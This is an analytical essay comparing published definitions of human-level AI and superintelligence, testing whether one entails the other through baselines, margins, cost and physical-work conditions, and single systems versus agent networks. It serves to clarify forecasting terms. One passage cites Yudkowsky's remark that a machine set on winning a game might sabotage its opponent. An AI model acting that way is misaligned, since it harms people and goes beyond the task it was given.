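Müller–Bostrom HLMI has to carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human". A "typical human" could mean a person picked at random or a typical member of the profession. Suppose surgery is scored from 0 to 100, and a random adult would score 2, a typical surgeon 75 and a machine 20. The machine would meet the standard for surgery on the first reading, even though no hospital would let it operate, but not on the second.

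The practitioner reading fits the sentence better, because a machine that scores 20 at surgery can't really "carry out" the profession. But the wording is ambiguous, so the expert who complained to Müller and Bostrom about the phrase had a point. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had clarified "most", but that change would have left "typical human" as it was.

Google DeepMind's definitions are similarly ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equate this with "Competent AGI", one of five levels that Morris and colleagues defined in an earlier paper. According to *What is AI superintelligence?*, an article from Australia's ADM+S Centre, a "competent" system is as good as 50% of skilled adults, while a system at the lower "emerging" level only has to match or slightly exceed an unskilled human. Yet Genewein and colleagues also place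 AGI at roughly the median performance of today's humans. That standard can be far lower than the median for skilled adults on tasks such as translating Latin, where the median human scores close to zero because most people don't know the language.

The ADM+S Centre also uses the image generator DALL-E to show how a system's level can depend on the benchmark. DALL-E might count as "virtuoso", a high level on the same scale, because it makes images that 99% of humans couldn't draw or paint. It might also count as "emerging", a low level, because it makes mistakes that no human would, such as mutant hands. The 99% refers to humans in general, most of whom can't paint well. DALL-E would rank lower against professional illustrators, even if it didn't make those mistakes.

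The median human is an especially weak baseline when a definition applies it to each task separately. GovAI's definition does this by requiring machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". Most adults have never trained for any given specialised task, so the median score on it is low. The median person can also differ from task to task, so the baseline is a composite that need not match any one person.

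GovAI describes the definition in the AI Impacts surveys as stricter, since it involves machines being "better than all humans at all tasks". The surveys' actual wording is "human workers". GovAI's paraphrase is a reasonable interpretation, but it replaces a vague baseline with the strongest individual one.

GovAI calculated that the American public gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, whereas AI researchers in the 2016 survey gave it the same chance by 2061. GovAI doubts that the different definitions explain the gap, partly because the gap seems too large and partly because an earlier pilot survey of the public had also produced early dates. It presents the pilot as a test of the researchers' definition, but the pilot question it quotes is about programs that complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". This baseline is about as weak as the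 one in the main survey, so the pilot can't show whether the public would have given later dates for machines that beat all humans.

Some definitions imply a strong baseline without naming one. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* says that AGI can execute "any cognitive task a human can accomplish". If only one living mathematician can prove a certain theorem, proving it is still a task a human can accomplish, so an AGI in this sense must be able to do it. For such all-or-nothing tasks, the baseline is therefore the best human in the field.

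### The best person and the best in each field

A machine can be better than any one person overall without being better than the best person in any field. Suppose that three specialists and a machine take tests in three fields:

| | Mathematics | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 95 | 30 | 30 | 52 |
| Lawyer | 30 | 95 | 30 | 52 |
| Doctor | 30 | 30 | 95 | 52 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

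The machine in the table has by far the highest average, but in each field some specialist beats it. So being better than any one person overall does not entail being better than the best person in each field. The reverse entailment holds as long as everyone's average uses the same weights, because a machine that beat the best specialist in each field would score higher than every person in every field, and therefore on average.

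Chalmers's AI+ has to beat the most intelligent human overall, whereas Good's machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a comparison like Good's in February 2026, when he said that superintelligence could eventually run a major company better than any executive or outperform top scientists in research, according to Outlook Business' *By 2028, More of the World's Intellectual Capacity*.

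The superintelligence question in Müller and Bostrom's poll is ambiguous in this respect. It concerns a machine that greatly surpasses "the performance of every human in most professions". This could mean that in most professions the machine surpasses everybody, or that it surpasses each person in most professions, though not necessarily the same ones. The machine in the table beats each of the three specialists, the mathematician, the lawyer and the doctor, by 50 points in the two fields outside their own. It thus greatly surpasses each of them in two fields out of three, but there is no field in which it surpasses all of them. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant the first, stronger claim, but a generalist machine could satisfy the second while remaining below expert level in every field.

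### Expert groups and a baseline that moves

Beating every individual doesn't imply beating a large group, because some projects are too big for one person. Genewein and colleagues imagine a group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work, or 5,000 careers of 40 years each. A machine that could do ten careers' worth of research would outperform any scientist who ever lived but still fall far short of the group. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that ASI should finish the same tasks at least about ten times faster, so it would need no more than about a year for the group's ten-year project.

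The bar was set as high as a large group of humans partly because it is hard to say what counts as a single AI. One ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with one human would then seem unfair to the human. Comparing it with a large group removes the need to decide whether the copies are one system or many.

In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky thinks the gap between individuals and groups matters less, at least for judgement. He writes that being superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain "should almost always imply" that no human or human group can spot a predictable error in the machine's estimates. That may well be true of a real superintelligence, but "almost always" allows exceptions, so it doesn't strictly follow from being superhuman or optimal in every domain.

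The human baseline changes with technology, so Genewein and colleagues fix it by limiting their group to the technology of 2010, which also keeps the group from simply building an ASI. But a large group is a stronger baseline than one expert only if both have the same tools. A biologist with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, might produce more structures in a month than thousands of biologists could have produced in ten years with the methods of 2010. On that task, a machine could outperform the 2010 group but still do worse than one biologist today.

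Other definitions fix the baseline at different dates. FRI AGI uses 2025. GovAI's definition uses 2018, and its "today" applies to the list of tasks as well as to the people. Suppose the best human engineers score 100 in 2025 and, with better tools, 180 in 2040, and a machine scores 150 in 2040. The machine is far superhuman by the 2025 baseline but below expert level by the standard of 2040. A superintelligence definition with a fixed baseline may therefore not entail a human-level definition that uses current experts, even if both refer to the best human in the field.

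### People who have AI themselves

At least one recent definition includes AI in the human baseline. According to The Decoder, the full policy paper for OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI systems that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI assistance. Goldman's *Fortune* article, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), leaves out the assistance and describes systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans".

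If assistance never makes people worse, OpenAI's definition entails Goldman's version, but not the other way round. Suppose that the smartest humans score 100 alone and 140 with AI, and that a new system scores 120. The new system is a superintelligence by Goldman's version but not by OpenAI's. However, assistance can make people worse, as the field experiment with management consultants showed. If the smartest humans scored 100 alone but only 80 with AI, a system that scored 90 would beat them when they used AI but not when they worked alone. Letting people ignore the AI whenever they do better alone would avoid this problem.

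A more serious question is which AI the humans may use. If they may use the system under test, and have enough time, they can hand in its answers. They would then do at least as well as the system on every task, so no system could qualify as a superintelligence. If they may use any other AI, a system could stop being a superintelligence without changing. Suppose one company has a system that beats everyone, and a rival then releases an equally good one. The smartest humans can now use the rival's system to tie with the first company's, which therefore no longer qualifies. The definition works better with a fixed assistant, such as the best AI available in 2025, for the same reason that Genewein and colleagues restrict their group to the technology of 2010.

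Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that lets humans use the system itself without becoming impossible to satisfy. On this "human obsolescence" definition, an ASI performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. It needs only to tie with the combined team, not to beat it. Write P for a score of general intelligence, A for the system and H for the group. If the people in the combined team may ignore the system, the team does at least as well as the people alone, so

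P(A) ≈ P(A and H together) ≥ P(H)

The system therefore roughly matches or exceeds the group, at least on an average score. Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition because it might be much more demanding than their own, and because readers could wrongly conclude from it that people would have no role left. Someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

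A definition can also use AI as the baseline instead of humans. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares a superintelligence with groups of human experts "or best-in-class automated baselines". The best chess program is a far stronger baseline than any human, but the best program for comforting a friend may be much weaker than an ordinary person, so a machine could beat it and still be below human level.

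### Margins and ceilings

A large margin above a weak baseline can require less than a small margin above a strong one. For a single task, let b be the performance of the baseline and m the margin by which the machine must exceed it. The required performance is

r = b + m

An AI that meets the superintelligence requirement on a task also meets the human-level one if r is at least as high for superintelligence as for human-level AI. In the chess example, suppose that "greatly exceeds" means a lead of 400 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. Greatly exceeding a typical player then requires a rating of 1,400, which is far below the 2,800 needed to match the champion. If both definitions use the champion as the baseline, superintelligence requires 3,200 and human-level AI requires 2,800, so any AI that meets the first requirement also meets the second.

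Most definitions leave "greatly" without a number. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* gives an explicit formula. It groups tasks into families and divides the machine's average lead over the experts in a family by the standard error of that lead:

margin = average lead / (standard deviation of the leads / √number of tasks)

The machine passes if the margin reaches a threshold such as 2. This is a test of statistical significance, and it measures how certain one can be that there is a lead, not how large the lead is. Suppose that the machine is ahead by an average of one point out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points:

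| Tasks in the family | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

The same one-point lead fails with 25 tasks but passes easily with 10,000, so anyone who wants "greatly" to mean a large difference would have to set a minimum for the lead itself.

The size of the margin has also become a policy question. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can increase as human capabilities grow, so the baseline for the margin would move. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts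 text, together with other evaluations. But a model's perplexity alone does not measure its distance from people. That would also require a human score on the same scale and a decision about whose score to use.

On some tasks, no machine can have a large margin, because people already do as well as possible. In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, and many people can learn to play without mistakes. The best a machine can do against them is to draw as well. A stronger baseline makes the problem more common. Here is an invented exam with a maximum of 100 points, on which "greatly better" means 20 points better:

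| Baseline | Its score | Score the machine needs | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 40 | 60 | yes |
| Typical practitioner | 75 | 95 | yes |
| 90th-percentile professional | 88 | 108 | no |
| Best human | 98 | 118 | no |

No machine can therefore satisfy a definition of superintelligence that requires it to be greatly better than the best humans at every task. The existence of such a superintelligence would entail the existence of human-level AI, but only because an impossible claim entails every claim, including that human-level AI does not exist. The rule about dates also holds trivially, since the date of superintelligence is "never", so a forecaster can't use it to learn anything about the date of human-level AI.

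Taken literally, Good's definition has this defect, because tic-tac-toe is an intellectual activity that his machine would have to "far surpass". Microsoft's definition has it too. *Pathways to AGI* summarises that definition as saying that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond that. Definitions with "virtually all" can treat such tasks as exceptions if there aren't too many.

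Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as either "strongly superhuman" (better than all humans by a significant margin) or at least "optimal" (impossible to improve on) in every cognitive domain. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where the machine needs only to play perfectly. Yudkowsky adds that a machine with a strong goal of winning a real game might do more, such as sabotaging its opponent, so whether its play is optimal depends on which actions count as part of the task.

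With this change, a machine can satisfy the definition, and the definition still entails matching the best humans in every domain, because the machine is either strongly superhuman, and so better than they are, or optimal, so that nobody can do better. But the machine might only equal humans in some domains, and AI Impacts HLMI requires machines to do every task "better" than human workers. If workers are already perfect at even one task, no machine can meet that requirement literally. A sensible reading would accept a tie in quality there, as long as the machine is cheaper.

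Perfect workers are rare. A clerk who copies numbers with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes per million numbers, so a machine that makes none is better. Whether it is greatly better depends on whether we measure accuracy, which rises by only 0.1 percentage points, or mistakes, which fall from 1,000 to zero.

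## Conditions that only one of the definitions contains

A machine that copies numbers without mistakes is better at the job than any clerk, but it doesn't satisfy AI Impacts HLMI if it costs more than a clerk. Making the machine more intelligent wouldn't change that. A side condition like cost can therefore keep a superintelligence from counting as human-level AI even when it beats the best humans at every task.

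Suppose a definition of human-level AI consists of a required level of ability, C, and a side condition, E. A definition of superintelligence, S, entails the whole only if it entails both parts:

S entails (C and E) only if S entails C and S entails E

If nothing in S bears on E, one can take a machine that fits S and, without altering its abilities, change its price or whatever else E concerns so that it fails E. It is then still a superintelligence but no longer human-level AI. An extra condition in S doesn't break the implication in this way. For example, Bostrom's definitions require an intellect, which only narrows the set of machines that must qualify as human-level AI.

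### Physical work, cost and human help

Bostrom's 2014 definition concerns "cognitive performance", whereas AI Impacts HLMI covers "every task", which includes physical tasks. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire has questions about when machines will be able to do the jobs of surgeons and truck drivers, and when they will fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Another question is about a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.

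A superintelligence running in a data centre before anyone had built a robot hand that could handle cloth properly would fit Bostrom's definition but not AI Impacts HLMI. It could explain how to fold a shirt better than any shop assistant, but it couldn't fold one. The HLMI definition covers "every task", which includes physical work, since the same survey also asks about laundry. This inability is arguably a failure of robotics rather than intelligence, because a person who loses the use of their hands doesn't become less intelligent. That is a good reason to leave physical work out of a definition of human-level AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute largely did by choosing non-physical occupations.

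In the Google DeepMind report, the extra condition is in the definition of ASI instead. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by "cognitive" tasks but ASI by virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A lack of physical skill therefore can't stop their ASI from being an AGI, but it might stop a system from being an ASI. They leave progress in robotics out of their report, so it is unclear whether a system that surpassed every research institute but couldn't do manual work such as plumbing would count as an ASI.

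AI Impacts HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, while FRI AGI may cost up to five times as much as they do. A superintelligence that costs $300 for work a person does for $100 meets the FRI condition but not the AI Impacts one, and at $600 it meets neither. The AI Impacts condition also applies to each task separately, so a superintelligence could be far cheaper than people at nearly everything and still fail because it costs slightly more than a person for one task, such as checking whether a door is locked.

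People easily overlook this condition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first AI Impacts survey and explained that its HLMI was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, partly because machines also had to be more cost-effective. Yet the abstract describes the forecast as being for "AI outperforming humans in all tasks", without mentioning cost or working unaided. Someone who read only the abstract would reasonably conclude that a superintelligence that outperformed humans in all tasks had to be HLMI.

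The 2022 questionnaire also asks about machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions, which it explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Because of the "or", a vastly more capable machine qualifies even if it costs twice as much as human workers, and so does a machine that does every job exactly as well as people at a thousandth of the cost. Neither machine is HLMI, which has to be both better and cheaper than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI already existed, so it came first within the survey, but superintelligence could come first if the two definitions were used separately.

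The natural reading of "unaided" is that no human does part of the task. It can't mean complete independence from people, because every machine needs someone to supply electricity and spare parts. Suppose a system designs better drugs than any research team, but only after a pharmacologist has prepared the data each time. The system isn't unaided, but whether it is superhuman at drug design depends on whether the definition of superintelligence tacitly rules out help. If help is allowed, the system gets credit for the result and is superhuman; if it gets credit only for what it can do alone, it isn't superhuman at drug design and so isn't a counterexample.

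In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a group of AI agents that hires people for the parts it can't do. They concede that this arguably makes the achievement trivial, since AGI or even ASI may be easy to reach with a human in the loop. They think it matters how much the people do and who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and outsource only physical or narrow specialist tasks, they still count the group as AGI or ASI "in a weaker sense". A superintelligence in this weaker sense wouldn't satisfy AI Impacts HLMI if there were a task that only the hired humans could do.

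### One system or many

A master key opens every door in a building. With an ordinary bunch of keys, every door has a key that opens it, but no key opens every door. Definitions of AI can hide the same difference. Write D(m, t) for "machine m does task t as well as the definition requires":

- one machine does everything: there is an m such that, for every t, D(m, t)
- every task has a machine: for every t, there is an m such that D(m, t)

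The first statement entails the second, because the same machine will serve for each task, but the second doesn't entail the first. Today's models resemble the case where only the second holds, at least in benchmark rankings. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of building AGI from many cooperating agents, points out that no single model dominates all benchmarks, although each benchmark has a leader.

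If two definitions agree in every other respect, the difference matters in one case out of four:

| | Human-level AI: one system does every task | Human-level AI: each task has some system |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: one system does every task | entailed | entailed |
| Superintelligence: each task has some system | not entailed | entailed |

Both of Bostrom's definitions refer to a single "intellect", and Müller–Bostrom HLMI refers to a single machine. The "unaided machines" of AI Impacts HLMI could be one or many. The surveys' definition of full automation is closer to describing a collection of machines, since it requires that for any occupation "machines could be built" to do it. "Machine intelligence", the term in Müller and Bostrom's question about superintelligence, can refer to one system or many. If it includes many, a collection of specialised programs could meet the condition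 of greatly surpassing every human in most professions, even though no single program could carry out most professions.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes a detailed case for such a collection, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". He observes that AI development itself consists of tasks, which developers can automate bit by bit. Eventually they have a set of AI services that can develop a new system whenever someone needs a new task done. No single task needs every skill, so none of the systems has to be general, yet together they can do anything at a superintelligent level. Drexler describes this general capacity as "a pool of functionality" rather than a thing or an agent.

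Drexler also expects high-level services to come before any AGI agents, which he thinks would probably emerge in a world that already had general superintelligent-level capabilities. If "AGI" means only a single general agent, and "superintelligence" means anything with the abilities of the pool of services, then Drexler predicts that superintelligence will come first.

Drexler warns against equating the pool of services with superintelligence as people usually imagine it, and he says that the "comprehensive" in his term is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. A fully developed pool would include a service that coordinated the others and gave users a seamless interface, so they couldn't tell whether one program or ten thousand did the work. If we go by what the pool can do, it is human-level AI as soon as it is superintelligent, but if we require a single general program, it may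 not be. Bostrom's 1998 reason for excluding companies and the scientific community was that they can't hold a real-time conversation, which doesn't settle the matter because the pool could.

Tomašev and colleagues describe how a smaller collection of agents might produce a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. A network that achieved general intelligence in this way would be a "patchwork AGI", and AGI would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. *Holos* (2026), which proposes infrastructure for long-term collaboration between agents, similarly suggests that AGI may turn out to be a property of a large ecosystem. In this sense of the word, AGI can't arrive later than a superintelligent network,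 because the network itself is the AGI.

None of this is strong evidence that networks will overtake single models. *Position* acknowledges there is still no concrete theoretical proof that networks are superior overall. But a counterexample to an entailment only has to be coherent, and a superintelligent network of narrow programs seems to be. Genewein and colleagues say that one ASI might consist of millions of copies, which is a different case. If each copy can do all the tasks at human level, human-level AI exists on either reading.

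### Machines that nobody has announced or adopted

Some forecasting questions require a public event. For example, the full title of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that the system must also be "tested, and publicly announced". Suppose a company finishes a superintelligence in March 2029 and keeps it secret until announcing it in June 2031. A superintelligence would then exist for more than two years while the question about the first general AI was still open.

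Requiring a test can have the same effect. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the question on another forecasting site, including its criteria. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, which a superintelligence can't have passed if nobody has given it the test. The criteria also require "a single unified software system", integrated enough to explain its own reasoning, rather than a set of specialised programs cobbled together. Drexler's pool might therefore fail the criteria even after an announcement.

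A superintelligence could also go unannounced because nobody had noticed it. Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork AGI might emerge spontaneously from a network of agents, with no clear moment of arrival, and that people might not recognise it immediately. They propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. FRI AGI has a similar condition, since it requires the system to be commercially available.

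It is sensible for a forecasting question to require an announcement, because nobody can score a forecast of an event they haven't heard of. The requirement does no harm if the question about superintelligence has it too. The order becomes unreliable when one compares the announcement of human-level AI with the mere existence of superintelligence. Metaculus' question about the interval between the two, for instance, uses the word "created" for the systems.

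AI Impacts, by contrast, tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". If a country bans machines from operating theatres, surgery still counts as something machines can do. A superintelligence that nobody wants to employ can therefore be HLMI if it meets the other conditions. If AI Impacts had asked when machines would be doing all the work, the same superintelligence would have been a counterexample.

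It is less clear how far feasibility extends beyond existing machines. Respondents to the questionnaire estimate the probability of HLMI "existing" by a certain year, but its definition of full automation only requires that machines "could be built". For separate tasks such as folding laundry, feasibility means that a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do the task within a year, even if no lab would choose to. If this one-year rule also applied to HLMI, the superintelligence without hands would remain a counterexample if suitable hands were three years away, but not if a lab could connect it to them within six months.

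In a patchwork, adoption helps create the capability. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the network's intelligence depends on how easily firms can substitute agents for human labour. If agents remain expensive to deploy, they will have few connections, and general intelligence will emerge later. Unlike a program, which exists even if nobody uses it, a network doesn't exist until someone connects it, even if connecting it would be feasible.

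### "It would soon fix that"

A natural reply is that a superintelligence would quickly remove all these obstacles. It could design the robot hand, lower its own running costs and take over the pharmacologist's work. Drexler himself writes that superintelligent-level services could presumably build an AGI agent, and that someone probably will unless others prevent it.

This may well be right, but it is a causal prediction about what happens after the superintelligence exists. On the first day, the superintelligence is still too expensive or can't do physical work, so human-level AI in the stricter sense doesn't exist yet. Superintelligence has therefore come first, even if only by a week.

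The delay can be estimated for cost. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by a factor of at least four per year if hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years. Suppose a superintelligence costs k times as much as human workers, its cost falls by a factor of g each year, and the workers' cost stays the same. The time until the two are equal is

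delay = log k / log g

| Initial cost compared with human workers | Cost falls 4× per year | Cost falls 10× per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 100 times as much | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 5.0 years | 3 years |

The faster rate is plausible, since Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten or more each year since 2023. A superintelligence might make it fall even faster. But they also warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing power.

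Researchers have disagreed widely about how fast technology would advance after such a milestone. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of explosive global technological improvement within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 50%. The question was about HLMI rather than superintelligence, and the answers are now ten years old, but they show that people forecast the speed of such changes rather than deduce it from a definition.

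Some obstacles might remain. Genewein and colleagues stress that ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent and would still face physical and computational limits. Obstacles can also be non-technical. For example, the owners of a superintelligence could forbid it to build robots, and might even use its intelligence to help keep it secret.

Still, a forecaster who accepts the reply is committed to a weaker version of the rule about dates. If human-level AI always arrives no later than d years after superintelligence, then

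T(H) ≤ T(S) + d

P(S by year t) ≤ P(H by year t + d)

If obstacles can delay human-level AI until at most two years after superintelligence, a forecaster who gives superintelligence a 50% chance by 2040 must give human-level AI at least 50% by 2042, but can give it less than 50% by 2040. If the forecaster sees a 10% chance of a longer delay, the minimum for 2042 falls to 40%.

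## Which published definitions entail which

The six published definitions of superintelligence and the five of human-level AI form thirty pairs. Superintelligence entails human-level AI in six pairs and does not in thirteen. In the other eleven, the answer depends on how one reads a phrase.

The verdicts assume the following readings of the definitions. "Most" means more than half, while "virtually all" and "practically every" mean the same large share. Fields, domains and cognitive tasks divide up the same mental work in different ways, so a large share of one is a large share of the others. Professions don't divide up the same work, because many of them involve physical work. Intellectual activities include most cognitive tasks, though perhaps not those that require social skills. "Humans" in Bostrom 2014 includes the best humans, as Bostrom probably intended, and the median in DeepMind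 AGI is the median of people in general. The superintelligence is a single system, and it only has to match people on tasks they already do perfectly. If it had to surpass them on those tasks, nothing could satisfy Good's definition, which would then trivially entail every other definition.

The slot that decides each verdict is in brackets:

| | FHI 2011 | Müller–Bostrom HLMI | AI Impacts HLMI | DeepMind AGI | FRI AGI |
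|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's machine | depends on the reading (domain) | depends on the reading (domain) | does not entail (domain, side conditions) | entails (quantifier) | does not entail (side conditions) |
| Best-brains wording | entails (domain) | depends on the reading (domain) | does not entail (quantifier, domain, side conditions) | entails (quantifier) | does not entail (quantifier, side conditions) |
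| Bostrom 2014 | depends on the reading (quantifier) | depends on the reading (domain) | does not entail (quantifier, domain, side conditions) | entails (quantifier) | does not entail (quantifier, side conditions) |
| Every-human wording | does not entail (quantifier) | entails (baseline, margin) | does not entail (quantifier, side conditions) | depends on the reading (domain) | does not entail (quantifier, side conditions) |
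| AI++ | depends on the reading (a scale replaces the quantifier) | depends on the reading (scale, domain) | does not entail (domain, side conditions) | depends on the reading (scale) | does not entail (side conditions) |
| DeepMind ASI | depends on the reading (quantifier) | depends on the reading (domain) | does not entail (quantifier, side conditions) | entails (side condition: an ASI has to be an AGI) | does not entail (quantifier, side conditions) |

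The definitions of AI Impacts HLMI and FRI AGI both limit the machine's cost. No superintelligence definition does, so none of them entails either one. DeepMind AGI is the easiest definition to meet, because a system only has to perform at the median level on most cognitive tasks.

Most verdicts for Müller–Bostrom HLMI depend on what counts as a profession. If every occupation counts, including cooking and roofing, a superintelligence without a body might be unable to carry out most professions. If only learned professions such as law and accountancy count, lacking a body hardly matters. The mismatch between professions and cognitive tasks also affects whether the every-human wording entails DeepMind AGI. A machine that greatly surpasses everyone in most professions might excel mainly at manual trades, which might involve too few cognitive tasks to make it an AGI.

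### Müller and Bostrom's own pair

Müller and Bostrom used "most professions" in both definitions and changed only the comparison with humans. Suppose a machine greatly surpasses every human in 60 out of 100 professions. The typical human is one of the humans it surpasses, so the machine also does at least as well as a typical human in those 60 professions, which makes it an HLMI. For any one of the 60, let a be the machine's performance, b the best human's, t the typical human's and m the margin:

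a ≥ b + m and b ≥ t, so a ≥ t

Both definitions use the word "most", so its vagueness doesn't block the entailment. Physical work doesn't block it either, because a machine that surpasses every roofer must be able to repair a roof. Neither definition mentions cost or an announcement.

Superintelligence might not entail HLMI, because a "machine intelligence" could be a collection of programs, for example sixty that are each brilliant at one profession, whereas an HLMI is a single machine.

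This objection is weaker than it looks. HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence", so both definitions use the words "machine intelligence". Someone who counts sixty programs as machine intelligence under one definition has little reason not to do so under the other. Müller and Bostrom also defined HLMI by behaviour, and a client who sent jobs to the collection would see it carry out most professions. The entailment fails only if a reader allows a collection in one definition but requires a single program in the other.

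The ambiguity of "every human in most professions" could do more damage. On the weaker reading, the machine surpasses each person in most professions, but not in the same ones for everybody. Suppose that typical practitioners score 85 in their own profession, the best score 95, and everyone scores 30 in all the others. A machine that scores 80 everywhere beats each person by 50 points in 99 professions out of 100. Yet there is no profession in which it reaches the level of a typical practitioner. Whether the entailment holds then depends on the meaning of "typical human" as well:

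| | "Typical human" means a typical person | "Typical human" means a typical practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| The machine surpasses everybody in the same professions | entails | entails |
| The machine surpasses each person in most professions, but in different ones | entails | does not entail |

Only one combination fails, and only under a reading of "every human" that Müller and Bostrom presumably didn't intend. Their pair is therefore ordered, unlike most pairs that combine definitions from different authors.

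### Bostrom 2014, Good and the AI Impacts surveys

Bostrom 2014 fails to entail AI Impacts HLMI for three reasons, each of which would be enough on its own. Here are three machines that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and each of them falls short of HLMI in only one way:

| What the machine does | What it lacks | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| Every task except one, more cheaply than people | It can't judge the rhythm of a melody | quantifier |
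| Every cognitive task, more cheaply than people | It has no hands | domain |
| Every task, including physical ones | Guarding a gate costs 1% more than a human guard | side condition |

Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense entails HLMI only if the definitions are changed to rule out all three counterexamples. Replacing "virtually all" with "all" in Bostrom's definition rules out only the machine that can't judge rhythm, so a superintelligence could still arrive before HLMI. Restricting HLMI to cognitive tasks deals with the machine without hands, and dropping the cost condition deals with the expensive guard.

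Good's machine comes closer, because Good wrote "all" and compared the machine with "any man however clever". It falls short only on physical work and cost. Its skill at designing machines doesn't guarantee that it meets both requirements. Even if robots that it had designed but nobody had built counted as feasible, the best possible design for some task might still cost more than a human worker.

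Good's machine would qualify as HLMI if HLMI only required machines to do every intellectual task at least as well as human workers, whatever the cost. Good's definition is therefore a better starting point than Bostrom's for anyone who wants superintelligence to entail human-level AI in a demanding sense.

### Social skills in the 2011 wording

Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence in terms of virtually all cognitive tasks, "including those requiring scientific creativity, common sense, or social skills". Read loosely, "including" only puts these tasks on the list, so the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows may be among them. Read strictly, it means that the machine must be able to do these tasks, so any exceptions must be other tasks.

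On the loose reading, Bostrom's 2014 definition entails the 2011 wording, because both use the phrase "virtually all". On the strict reading it doesn't, because "virtually all" allows a superintelligence some exceptions, and these might be social skills.

How bad such a superintelligence could be with people depends on how many tasks need social skills. Suppose there are 1,000 cognitive tasks and "virtually all" allows 20 failures. If only 15 tasks need social skills, the machine may fail all of them. If 300 do, it can do at least 280 of them by the coverage bound, or 93%. The larger number seems more realistic, since teaching, selling, managing and negotiating all need social skills. A machine that was hopeless at all of these would hardly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. But the strict reading can still exclude a machine that fails 20 of the 300, so whether the entailment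 holds depends on the reading.

Bostrom's best-brains wording from 1998 avoids the problem because it lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, which are almost the same abilities as in the 2011 definition. Any reading of the list can be applied to both definitions. The only difference is that the 1998 wording has "general wisdom" in place of "common sense", and it is hard to imagine an intellect that is much wiser than the wisest people but has no common sense. The 1998 wording therefore entails the 2011 one. Bostrom's 2014 definition no longer lists the abilities, so it is less clear whether it entails the 2011 definition.

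All this assumes that "can substitute for humans" refers only to ability. A business owner might say that a machine can't substitute for a clerk if it costs a thousand times as much. On that reading, the 2011 wording has an unstated cost condition, and none of the six superintelligence wordings entails it.

### What a single scale costs

Chalmers's three levels are ordered because he assumed that one number measures the intelligence of every system. Write I for that number:

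AI: I ≥ I(average human)

AI+: I > I(most intelligent human)

AI++: I ≥ I(most intelligent human) + [I(most intelligent human) − I(mouse)]

Suppose the average human has a value of 100, the most intelligent human 150 and a mouse 5. AI++ then starts at 295, so any AI++ system is also above 150 and 100. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the most intelligent human is above both the average human and the mouse.

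Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score similarly. Because the score puts intelligence on a continuum, they see no need for exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, as long as the two are far apart. On a continuum, ASI entails AGI wherever one sets the thresholds, provided the ASI threshold is higher.

This simplicity depends on assuming that intelligence falls on a single scale with a human level on it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that people differ so much in any kind of cognitive work that there is no "human level". He also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, which correlate imperfectly in people and may correlate quite differently in AI. An AI would then surely be far beyond human level in some respects and well below it in others. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether such an AI is more or less intelligent than an average person.

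One might try to do without the number and call one system more intelligent than another if it is better at most abilities. But this can destroy the order altogether. Here is an invented example with three abilities:

| | Mathematics | Recognising faces | Telling jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90 | 60 | 30 |
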